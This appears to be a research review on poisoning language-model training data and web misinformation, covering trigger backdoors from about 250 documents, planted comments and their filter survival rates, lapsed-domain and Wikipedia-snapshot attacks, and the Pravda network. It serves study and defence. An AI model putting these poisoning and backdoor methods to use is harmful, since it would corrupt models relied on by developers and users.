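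### Do models give reliable sources more weight?

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that a source's past reliability can affect how much a model later learns from it. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about famous people, whose names they had replaced with random strings. Other documents contained definitions linking a string to a name. Each definition began with one of two tags, also a random string. One tag marked reliable definitions, which always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and the other marked unreliable ones, which never did.

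In a second stage, the researchers trained the model only on new, correct definitions. Afterwards it answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The tags had no meaning before the experiment, so the difference must come from how reliable each tag had been in the first stage. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. It became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was greater in larger models.

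When the researchers asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. This doesn't fit the other results, and the researchers could not explain it.

In this experiment, a tag counted as "reliable" if it helped predict other training text, whether or not that text was true. Posts on an antivaccine forum predict other posts on the same forum well but predict medical textbooks badly. There are many more medical textbooks, but the experiment doesn't show how a model would weigh one against the other.

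Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested something closer to real misinformation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 machine-written documents that all supported one false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that professionals bake cakes at 450°F. They then rewrote the documents to change how credible they looked:

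- attributing the claims to real and respected people and institutions;
- attributing them to believable but invented ones;
- removing every name and sign of authority;
- replacing technical language with everyday wording.

The first three versions worked equally well. Everyday wording weakened the effect on some tests, especially one that gave the model highly technical text. The rewriting had also made the documents more generic, so the researchers could not tell which change was responsible. Whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly mattered much more than how authoritative they seemed.

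This is evidence against a simple version of the idea that an official name makes a false claim more damaging. It is weaker evidence about forums, because even the plainest documents in the experiment were coherent, and nothing in the training had shown any of the styles to be unreliable. The false documents also made up half of the fine-tuning data, which may be enough to hide small differences between styles.

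### The case for treating the two differently

Put together, this research suggests an argument for why machine-written misinformation might be worse than forum posts. Each step has different support.

1. Forum posts carry marks of their origin, such as greetings, slang, personal stories and nicknames for vaccines. This is plain from reading them, and software can partly recognize the claims too. In *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026), GPT-5.1 sorted Portuguese WhatsApp messages into misinformation and other text with an F1 of 0.786.
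2. A model can tie a claim to such marks and leave it out when writing in another style. The experiments with Alpaca and invented arithmetic support this. Its application to vaccines is an inference.
3. Assistants usually answer medical questions in the style of a clinic or an encyclopedia, because post-training pushes them towards it.
4. Machine-written misinformation can use that same style. Generating it is easy, as Alber's team showed, but the idea that the claims then carry over more readily into an assistant's answers is an inference.
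5. Token for token, machine-written misinformation therefore does more harm than forum posts. This is a prediction, and Slocum's results give some reason to doubt it.

The most quoted support for the argument comes from tests of how models respond to text in a prompt. In a study in The Lancet Digital Health, Omar, Klang and colleagues gave models false medical information in different settings. The models accepted it in about 32% of cases overall, almost 47% when it appeared in a hospital discharge note and 9% when it came from a Reddit post, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Klang concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

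But the notes and the posts also contained different claims. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* explains that the notes were real documents with one invented recommendation, such as cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed esophagus. The Reddit posts were common health myths. Models have probably seen many rebuttals of common myths but none of advice the researchers had just made up, which could explain some of the gap between 47% and 9%. A fairer test would put the same claim into both settings.

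Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided part of this problem by inventing the sources. They gave 13 open models documents that contradicted one another, and the models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. In both studies, the text was in the model's prompt. During training, a model takes in information through millions of small adjustments, so a preference for certain sources in a prompt need not carry over to training.

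### Five differences between forums and generated articles

| | Antivaccine forums and sites | Machine-written misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | limited by how much people write | about $5 per million tokens in Alber's test |
| Repetition | the same slogans and pasted articles | new wording every time |
| Style | usually personal and recognizable | any style, including a clinic's |
| Concentration | a few sources supply much of it | easy to spread over many small sites |
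| Rebuttals | plentiful for old claims | scarce for newly invented ones |

Antivaccine forums began accumulating posts decades before machine-written misinformation appeared, but nobody can expand them at will. At 50 tokens a post, 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is 3 million posts. Anyone could generate that much text for a few hundred dollars, but it would still have to be crawled and get past the filters.

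Deduplication removes many pasted articles but leaves reworded ones. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. Simple rewordings of one text were enough to change the model's answers to direct questions. With more varied documents, the false claim also affected related tasks, such as writing the software for a smart oven. A mixture of generated news stories, guides and research summaries might therefore affect a model more than the same number of forum posts on one theme. But forum threads also have some variety, since people apply the same belief to school rules, travel and family quarrels.

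Nearly two-thirds of antivaccine disinformation on social media came from 12 sources, according to a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that the medical blog Respectful Insolence discussed. If such disinformation is even roughly as concentrated on the open web, a short blocklist would remove much of it. But the report covered social media, where crawlers see only part of what people post, and copies on other sites would survive. A blocklist is also of little use against new sites, including those that advertisers and propaganda networks set up to influence chatbots.

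Doctors, journalists and health agencies have been rebutting the claim that vaccines cause autism for more than 20 years. Many of their replies repeat the claim before calling it false, so the claim and its rebuttal appear together in training data. A newly invented claim usually has no published rebuttals. One example from Alber's team was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anesthesia, which few people would have thought to rebut. General medical knowledge still offers some protection against such a claim. In Slocum's experiments, false claims were harder to implant when the model initially rated them as less plausible, and these initial ratings explained around 60% of the variation on most measures. Claims that contradicted basic science often failed when the researchers challenged the model about them.

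Sources that rebut antivaccine claims can also change. Joshi and colleagues used the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as an example of a truthful source on vaccines. In November 2025, the CDC rewrote its web page on autism and vaccines to say that studies had not ruled out a link. Newer crawls may therefore contain an antivaccine argument on a health agency's website and in its style, with no language model involved.

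These differences make machine-written misinformation a greater danger than antivaccine forums for claims that are new, plausible and obscure. For old claims about vaccines, it would have to compete with a large amount of text for and against them, though Alber's vaccine test suggests that it can still have some effect.

### How assistants answer vaccine questions

In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots health questions that attract misinformation, ten on each of five subjects. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports that two experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The chatbots answered best on vaccines, followed by cancer, and worst on athletic performance and nutrition.

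Vaccines attract an enormous amount of false text, so the amount of false text on a subject probably doesn't by itself explain this ranking. Accurate writing and rebuttals may limit the damage. Developers may also have taken particular care over vaccines in post-training, and questions about measles shots may have clearer right answers than questions about protein powder. The audit can't separate these explanations.

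Other tests had mixed results. In the Lancet Digital Health study, OpenAI's GPT models were the least likely to accept false medical claims, while other models accepted up to 63.6% of them. For CBS News in September 2026, Gounder asked the US government's chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and got both right and wrong answers (*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). In the WhatsApp test, the newer GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5.1, and a much simpler statistical classifier did about as well as either. A model may give sound advice when asked about a vaccine and still fail to detect a false claim in a pasted message.

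All these systems were finished products, so post-training may have hidden what their base models had learned from antivaccine forums. To find out, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the forum posts and one without, and test each before and after post-training.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of the training experiments above used antivaccine forums. Alber and Slocum generated their documents, Krasheninnikov used invented definitions, and Joshi used quiz questions and arithmetic. GPT-4chan was trained on posts from a real fringe forum, but on more than a small dose of them.

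A direct comparison would hold the claims constant and vary where the text came from and how it was written. Take a set of false claims that appear on real forums, and build four batches of text with the same number of tokens and the same claims in the same proportions:

| | Forum style | Clinic style |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote the original | real forum posts | the posts, rewritten as health articles |
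| A model wrote the original | the articles, rewritten as forum posts | generated health articles |

If the two clinic-style batches do more harm, style is the likely cause. If both batches in the bottom row do more harm, generated text must have some other harmful property, such as greater consistency. If all four do about the same harm, the argument from style fails and developers can concentrate on the amount of false text, whoever wrote it.

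Each batch would replace ordinary web pages in an otherwise identical corpus, at doses of perhaps 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. There would also be two control corpora, one left unchanged and one with accurate vaccine articles in place of the same pages. Researchers should also repeat the main comparison with rebuttals added, which models can write cheaply. In *Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets* (2025), several models wrote replies to 40 antivaccine tweets, and even small ones often did better than two human writers on accuracy and structure. The human writers had only average expertise, so a doctor should still check the rebuttals.

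*From Generation to Detection* (2025) lists the main labelled collections of real posts, which are small. ANTi-Vax has 5,751 tweets with misinformation, and a set of comments from the health forum MedHelp has 887. At 50 tokens per post, the two total about 330,000 tokens, a third of the smallest dose in a corpus of 100 billion tokens. To reach that dose, researchers would need to collect at least 20,000 posts from forum archives and have experts check a sample of the labels.

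The tests should cover each claim with a plain question, a worried parent's forum post and a request for a clinic leaflet. According to the persona hypothesis, training on real forum posts should mainly change the answers to the parent's post, and training on generated articles should mainly change the answers to the plain question and the leaflet request. Questions about nutrition, cancer and other vaccines would show whether the damage spreads, and ordinary benchmarks would show whether general ability suffers. Every test should run on both the base model and the finished assistant.

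The effects may be small, so the number of answers matters. To detect a change in the rate of false answers from p₁ to p₂ with the usual standards of significance and an 80% chance of success, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 20% to 24.8% would require about 1,200 independent answers per group, and detecting a relative increase of 4.8%, from 20% to 21%, would require more than 25,000. Two models trained on identical data also differ somewhat by chance, so each corpus needs several training runs. Those runs would probably cost far more than writing the misinformation.

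## Deliberate poisoning with a small number of documents

The NYU team measured its vaccine misinformation as a share of the training tokens. That measure makes sense when the corpus also contains accurate text on the same subject, but it can be misleading when an attacker wants a model to learn something that nothing else in the corpus contradicts.

Poisoning 0.1% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take 15 billion tokens, more than most attackers could hope to plant. A larger corpus makes a model safer if poisoning requires a fixed share of the data, but gives no protection if it requires a fixed number of documents. A larger corpus also gives the attacker more websites to choose from.

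### Earlier poisoning experiments

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied whether an outsider could get chosen material into a training set. They began with ten image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, from which each user downloaded the pictures. Some of the addresses had lapsed, and anyone who bought them could change what later users received. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. They poisoned only a private copy of one, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. A model trained on that copy misclassified the targeted picture 60% of the time.

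Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps any that is on the page when it is taken. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. The estimate does not include the effect of Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its power to ban people.

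The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used the lapsed addresses this way, and found none. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted checks that reveal when a file has changed. In 2023 the researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, but services such as Poison Fountain now deliberately offer crawlers faulty text.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained language models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned 0.1% of this data, then gave the models ordinary post-training on clean data. Of the four behaviors they tried to plant, three were backdoors, which a model shows only when its input contains a certain phrase, called the trigger, and one had no trigger.

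| Planted behavior | Trigger | Still measurable after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | yes | yes |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | yes | yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | yes | no |
| Preferring a chosen product or stating a chosen falsehood | no | yes |

The gibberish response also persisted at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the poisoning.

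The last behavior is the closest to misinformation, because it affects everyone who asks about the subject. One falsehood was that California is larger than Texas. But the attack used a large amount of poisoned text, 100 million tokens for 100 comparisons, or about a million each if divided evenly.

Every model in this experiment trained on the same amount of text, so the share of planted text and its quantity always changed together. The results therefore couldn't show which of the two mattered.

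### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

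Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. A model had learned the backdoor if it wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured the perplexity of the output and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50.

Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, and their perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200. None learned it reliably from 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

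Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. Kilcher's bots wrote nearly twice that much in a day, by the estimate used earlier for GPT-4chan. But their posts shared no trigger, and they resembled a lot of other text from the same board.

The researchers also tested a second backdoor, which made a partly trained model switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

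They also poisoned the fine-tuning of two finished assistants, so that a trigger would make the assistants comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But fine-tuning data seldom comes straight from the open web, so an attacker would usually need access to the developer's own data.

The main experiment leaves out post-training, and the gibberish it trained models to produce is fairly harmless. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behavior. The largest model was also trained on only 260 billion tokens, and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is nearly 60 times as large.

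Anthropic adds that an attacker's main problem is getting any chosen text through the crawl and the filters, not the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one page entered a corpus could simply make that page longer.

### Why a rare trigger needs so little text

Suppose that a model predicts what comes after a phrase from how often each continuation followed it in training. If n planted documents contain the phrase and m other documents do too, the planted continuation makes up

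n / (n + m)

of what the model has seen. An invented trigger appears nowhere else, so m = 0 and the planted share is 100%, however large the corpus is.

If 100,000 documents already answer a question, the same 250 planted documents make up 0.25% of the text on it. In a corpus ten times as large, with a million such documents, their share falls to 0.025%, and the attacker would need 2,500 planted documents to restore it to 0.25%. The original 250 would still make up all of the text containing the trigger.

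This is a simplification, since a real model also learns from similar phrases. It needs repeated examples too, which is probably why 100 documents were too few. But the simplification explains how a fixed number of documents can plant a response to a nonsense phrase without being enough to change a model's answers to parents' questions about measles.

Many subjects fall between these extremes. The web may contain almost no text about a minor official, a little-known company or an incident that never happened, except what an attacker writes. The attacker then needs no secret phrase, because the subject's name serves as one.

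### Comments on other people's websites

An attacker can plant text on popular websites without owning them by posting comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would get from a web page into a finished corpus. They searched 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with planted ones and ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Olmo 3.

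- Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
- Heuristic rules passed 28.8% of the pages that were left.
- Language filters passed 40.4% of those.
- The quality classifier passed 47.1% of those.

The last three figures multiply to 5.5%. The chance that a comment aimed at a random crawled page reaches the corpus is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or about 0.13%

At that rate, getting 250 comments into a corpus takes roughly 190,000 attempts. Only about 6,500 of these would reach a page that allows comments, and the rest would fail at once.

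The true number of attempts is probably higher, because the 3.4% figure includes all pages that display comments, and many of those would not accept a new one. In a larger sample, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker who could use only those pages would need more than 800,000 attempts to get 250 surviving comments. Spam filters and moderators would also block some attempts. The researchers tested posting only on private copies of blogging software, so they did not measure how real websites would respond.

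The filters passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. When a filter scores a whole page, the score depends mostly on the article above the comments. Repeatedly revising the comments with a language model didn't noticeably raise the pass rate. Advertisements, which also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, failed completely because the crawler doesn't save their text.

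Combining this estimate with the figure of 250 is also a problem because the documents in the backdoor experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. So 250 comments hold about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents. Neither study tested whether so little text is enough.

### What the planted comments did to models

Graf and colleagues then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on corpora containing planted text. The text favored one of two competitors, such as Citroën over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna, and used no trigger. For each pair, they planted 40 short questions and answers, repeated to reach the intended dose. They tested the models on 20 other questions by checking which of the two names had the higher probability in the favorable answer. In clean models, the favored name had the higher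 probability slightly more than half the time.

The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, before and after instruction tuning on clean data. The token counts are calculated from the 40 training tokens per parameter that each model received.

| Parameters | Dose | Planted tokens | Shift in base model | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
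| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the same dose of 0.001%, the larger base model shifted nearly four times as much as the smaller one, but it had also seen 20 times as much planted text. Plotted against the number of planted tokens, the results for these two models and the three sizes between them fall roughly on one curve, which rises to about 20 points and then levels off. This suggests that the amount of planted text can matter more than its share even without a trigger, at least for comparisons that seldom appear on other pages. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, however.

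The amounts of poisoned text are large for an attack through comments. The smallest dose for the 1.3-billion-parameter model is equivalent to about 10,000 comments, which would take around 8 million attempts at a success rate of 0.13%.

Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%. The three remaining shifts in the largest model don't increase with the dose, and each was measured with only 20 test questions per pair of names, so they may be mostly noise.

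The planted texts in the table carried labels for a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily search for. Unlabelled versions, the most natural-looking comments, had almost the same effect on the largest base model, a shift of 18.2 points. After tuning, the shift in that model was −0.3 points, leaving no detectable preference.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the test compared probabilities instead of looking at answers the models wrote. The survival estimate depends on one set of filters and uses Common Crawl as a stand-in for large developers' private crawlers.

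The results are also hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that planted preferences persisted in finished models with up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups used different post-training data and planted different numbers of comparisons, and no one has yet established which difference matters. The newest evidence on triggers is more worrying. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a planted trigger response survived clean post-training, and that the effect was stronger in larger models, up to the 4 billion parameters they tested.

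This is probably because clean post-training data never contains the trigger, so the model has little chance to unlearn the response. But the many ordinary questions and answers in that data could weaken a mild preference between two car makers.

Rewriting, by contrast, removes gibberish more reliably than it removes biased claims. Graf and colleagues had a language model paraphrase poisoned pages, as developers do when they make synthetic training text. Claims that favored one brand survived in 65.3% of the pages, while the trigger followed by gibberish survived in only 1.2%, since a model asked for good English prose usually drops nonsense.

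### The Pravda network

The best-known real case of mass publication supposedly aimed at models is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that automatically republish propaganda in many languages. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, it later grew to 182 domains and subdomains targeting at least 74 countries and regions.

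The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites seem to attract few human readers, and the group's explanation was "LLM grooming", the mass publication of text so that language models will absorb it. The group inferred this motive from how the network behaves, and described the flooding of training data as likely.

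In March 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the Moscow-based network had spread. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in 18.2%.

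The report refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning pages they looked up, although people often cite this result as proof that propaganda has entered training data. Some of the stories dated from as late as February 2025, weeks before the report came out, so the chatbots could hardly have learned those in pretraining.

A later audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), found much less repetition. Researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the Pravda link to support a falsehood. Most of the others warned readers about the claim, although about a third of them presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

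The audit's criticisms of NewsGuard are that it did not publish its full set of prompts, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. In an informal retest published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot labeled two of NewsGuard's stories as false.

The lower figure also has weaknesses. Each prompt accounts for 32 of the 416 answers, or 7.7%, so a different choice of prompts could have changed the result substantially. Three of the 13 prompts covered broad claims that the press had already thoroughly debunked, so they were likely to produce good answers. The true rate for ordinary users is unknown because neither test used questions that people had really asked.

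Nearly all the Pravda citations came in response to narrow prompts about details that only Pravda sites had covered, such as particular claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The audit concludes that the citations resulted from a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. It also concludes that successful grooming would have produced citations across many kinds of prompt.

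The two explanations are less separate than that conclusion implies. A network that invents a story about a laboratory also creates the void, because nobody else has written about an event that didn't happen. Even according to the audit, people can create voids artificially. In the earlier formula, m is then close to zero, so a small amount of planted text should have the most effect, whether a model learns it in training or finds it by searching.

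### Learned in training or fetched by search

Many chatbots search the web when someone asks a question and put the pages they find into the model's prompt. This is called retrieval, and it can produce a false answer even if the model's training data was clean. A developer can block a website from search results in minutes, but removing something a model has learned may mean training it again.

A citation to a Pravda site is evidence that the chatbot retrieved the page, but it doesn't show what the model learned in training. Testers can separate the two by asking the same question with search switched off, or by using a base model without web access. Neither the audit nor NewsGuard's published summary reports such a comparison.

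In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) studied retrieval on its own. They collected ten web pages from Google for each of 1,000 questions with known answers. Then they added machine-written articles one at a time until these made up two-thirds of the pages for each question. Either a traditional keyword-ranking method, BM25, or a small language model chose the ten best results, and another model wrote an answer from them.

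The test used two kinds of article. For the first, a model combined the real pages into new articles optimized for search. For the second, a model wrote an engaging draft and then replaced facts with plausible errors. The table shows the results when two-thirds of the pages were synthetic.

| | Share of top ten results that were synthetic | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
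| Optimized articles, BM25 | 81% | 68.2% | 67.7% |
| Optimized articles, language model ranking | 80% | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| Articles with planted errors, BM25 | 19% | 68.2% | 65.6% |
| Articles with planted errors, language model ranking | 0.1% | 68.4% | 67.9% |

The optimized articles took over the search results without making the answers worse. It helps explain this that 66.8% of them were factually correct, compared with 51.7% of the original web pages. But the sources became less varied, so a reader might see ten results that all reworded the same few pages.

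The articles with errors did little damage, even when BM25 retrieved them. Their share of the BM25 results peaked at 24%, when half of the pages were synthetic, but the answering model almost never cited them. The experiment doesn't establish that language models can recognize false articles. The optimized articles drew on the real pages and included their keywords, while the erroneous ones were written without them. The ranking model may have rejected the erroneous articles because they answered the question less directly.

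Yu and colleagues also started every question with ten ordinary web pages, so the false articles always competed with other pages. In a data void, there may be no other pages to rank, so a ranking method that puts bad pages last would still return them.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

The newest evidence about Pravda and training data comes from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. The lab's earlier *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia citations and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts. These links can lead people and crawlers to the network's sites, and most training corpora include Wikipedia itself.

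DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports a direct search of Common Crawl, which held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. An average snapshot has 1.59 billion usable pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one snapshot, they would make up about one page in 40,000. If the Olmo 3 pipeline kept them at its average rate, about 500 would reach the corpus.

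DFRLab expects this material to "almost certainly skew" future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but this is still a prediction. Articles about the war in Ukraine as a whole would compete with an enormous amount of other reporting, so the risk is more plausible for obscure stories and in languages with less text online.

To see whether archived propaganda reaches a model, the researchers used the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the rest. They couldn't test Pravda this way, because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The tests on other propaganda had mixed results:

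- The model reproduced an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023.
- It did not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian influence campaign, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.
- It did not reproduce articles from Glassbridge, a network of sites that spread Chinese state media. The crawler had saved those pages without their text, because the text loads only when a browser runs the page's code.

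The number of archived pages is therefore a poor guide to what a model has memorized. Repetition may have helped the model memorize the RT article, which other sites may have copied. A model that has memorized an article also won't necessarily repeat its claims when asked a plain question.

Some developers have taken precautions without waiting for better evidence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open multilingual model whose developers removed websites sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network, from its training data. This takes little effort, but the network often moves between domains, so the list of blocked sites would need regular updates.

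## What toxic and junk posts do to a model

Propaganda networks work to get their pages into training corpora, but insults and empty chatter end up there without any such effort because people post so much of both. Several groups have measured how this kind of text affects a model, and the results depend heavily on how much of it the model was trained on and at what stage.

### Removing toxic pages

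In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one thing about the training data at a time. In some runs they removed pages from C4 that scored high for toxicity on Perspective, an automatic scoring service trained on online comments. In others they removed pages that scored poorly on a quality classifier, which favors text resembling Wikipedia and books. They also reversed each filter, removing the least toxic pages or the highest-scoring ones.

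The researchers measured abusive output by giving each model the start of a text and scoring what it wrote next. They also tested how well the models recognized abuse and answered questions, but only after fine-tuning them on examples of each task, so any differences in those results remained after fine-tuning. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

| Pages removed from C4 | Text kept | Abusive output | Recognizing abuse | Answering questions |
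|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic, mild filter | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic, medium filter | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic, strict filter | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Lowest quality, mild filter | 91% | +7.3% | −0.1% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, medium filter | 73% | +11.1% | +1.2% | +1.2% |
| Lowest quality, strict filter | 46% | +9.6% | +1.8% | +0.7% |
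| Highest quality | 73% | +9.7% | −0.9% | −3.1% |

The strict toxicity filter halved abusive output but made the model worse at recognizing abuse. The largest drop, from 84.2 to 75.6, was on a set of examples designed to fool classifiers. A model that has seen few insults has fewer examples to draw on when moderating a forum. The medium filter was a better compromise because it cut abusive output by a third with a small loss in recognition.

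Question answering also got worse, although the questions had nothing to do with abuse. Longpre and colleagues caution that this may be because the model had less training text. But the strict quality filter removed even more text, and question answering still improved slightly.

Filtering for quality can make a model more abusive, partly because quality and toxicity scores measure different things. Books scored high for quality because they contain well-edited sentences, but they also had the most profanity and sexual content of any source in The Pile. Advertisements and lists of product codes are poor text but not abusive. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pages contain strong language, and a quality filter removes 270 pages, including only five of those 50. The share of pages with strong language then rises from 5% to 6.2%.

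Tests on The Pile fit this explanation. Leaving out all the books reduced abusive output by 6.2%. Leaving out a group of chat logs, emails and subtitles changed it by only 0.4%, but that group was much smaller.

The explanation can't be complete, because removing the highest-quality pages also increased abusive output. The increases themselves are uncertain. They come mainly from one set of prompts about gender, race and religion. On those prompts, the model trained on unfiltered C4 scored 3.4 in this comparison but 3.9 in the one for toxicity filters. With 3.9 as the baseline, the medium quality filter would have raised abusive output by about 6% instead of 11%. The researchers had the budget for only one training run on most versions of the data, so the fall in abuse from toxicity filtering is much better established than the rise from quality filtering.

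*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) found that removing abuse harmed models less than earlier work had suggested. Cleaning up a corpus before training made models much less toxic, with a negligible effect on other tasks. The models' writing became slightly worse, and the researchers warn that strong detoxification can weaken sarcasm and emotion.

### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, adding abusive posts to a clean corpus. (They are not the Li and colleagues who built DCLM-Baseline.) They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4. They then trained further versions from scratch, mixing in 4chan posts from the archive Kilcher had used for GPT-4chan and raising the posts' share in steps of five percentage points to 25%. They trained each version twice.

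Adding 4chan data had little effect on general ability. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed between 51% and 52%. With the total number of tokens held constant, MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2% without 4chan to 32.8% with a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% with a 25% share. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so models this small have little room to show a decline.

The models became more abusive, as one would expect. The researchers thought these models would also be easier to correct, because they would have a clearer internal representation of abuse.

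### A direction for toxicity

A model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as points in a space with many dimensions. A concept has a linear representation if moving in one fixed direction through that space corresponds to having more or less of it. To look for such a direction, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that calculates

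w · h + b

from the activations h. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the result is positive for toxic text and negative for harmless text. The weights then give the direction.

A model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

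where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

The first experiment used a toy model that had to learn 12 patterns with only four dimensions. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, its directions were heavily entangled with others. As the group's share increased, its entanglement dropped sharply towards the average of about 0.8. This is probably because confusing two patterns increases the training loss more when both are common, so training does more to separate them. In a corpus with hardly any abuse, the direction for toxicity may similarly overlap with those for anatomy, religion or anger.

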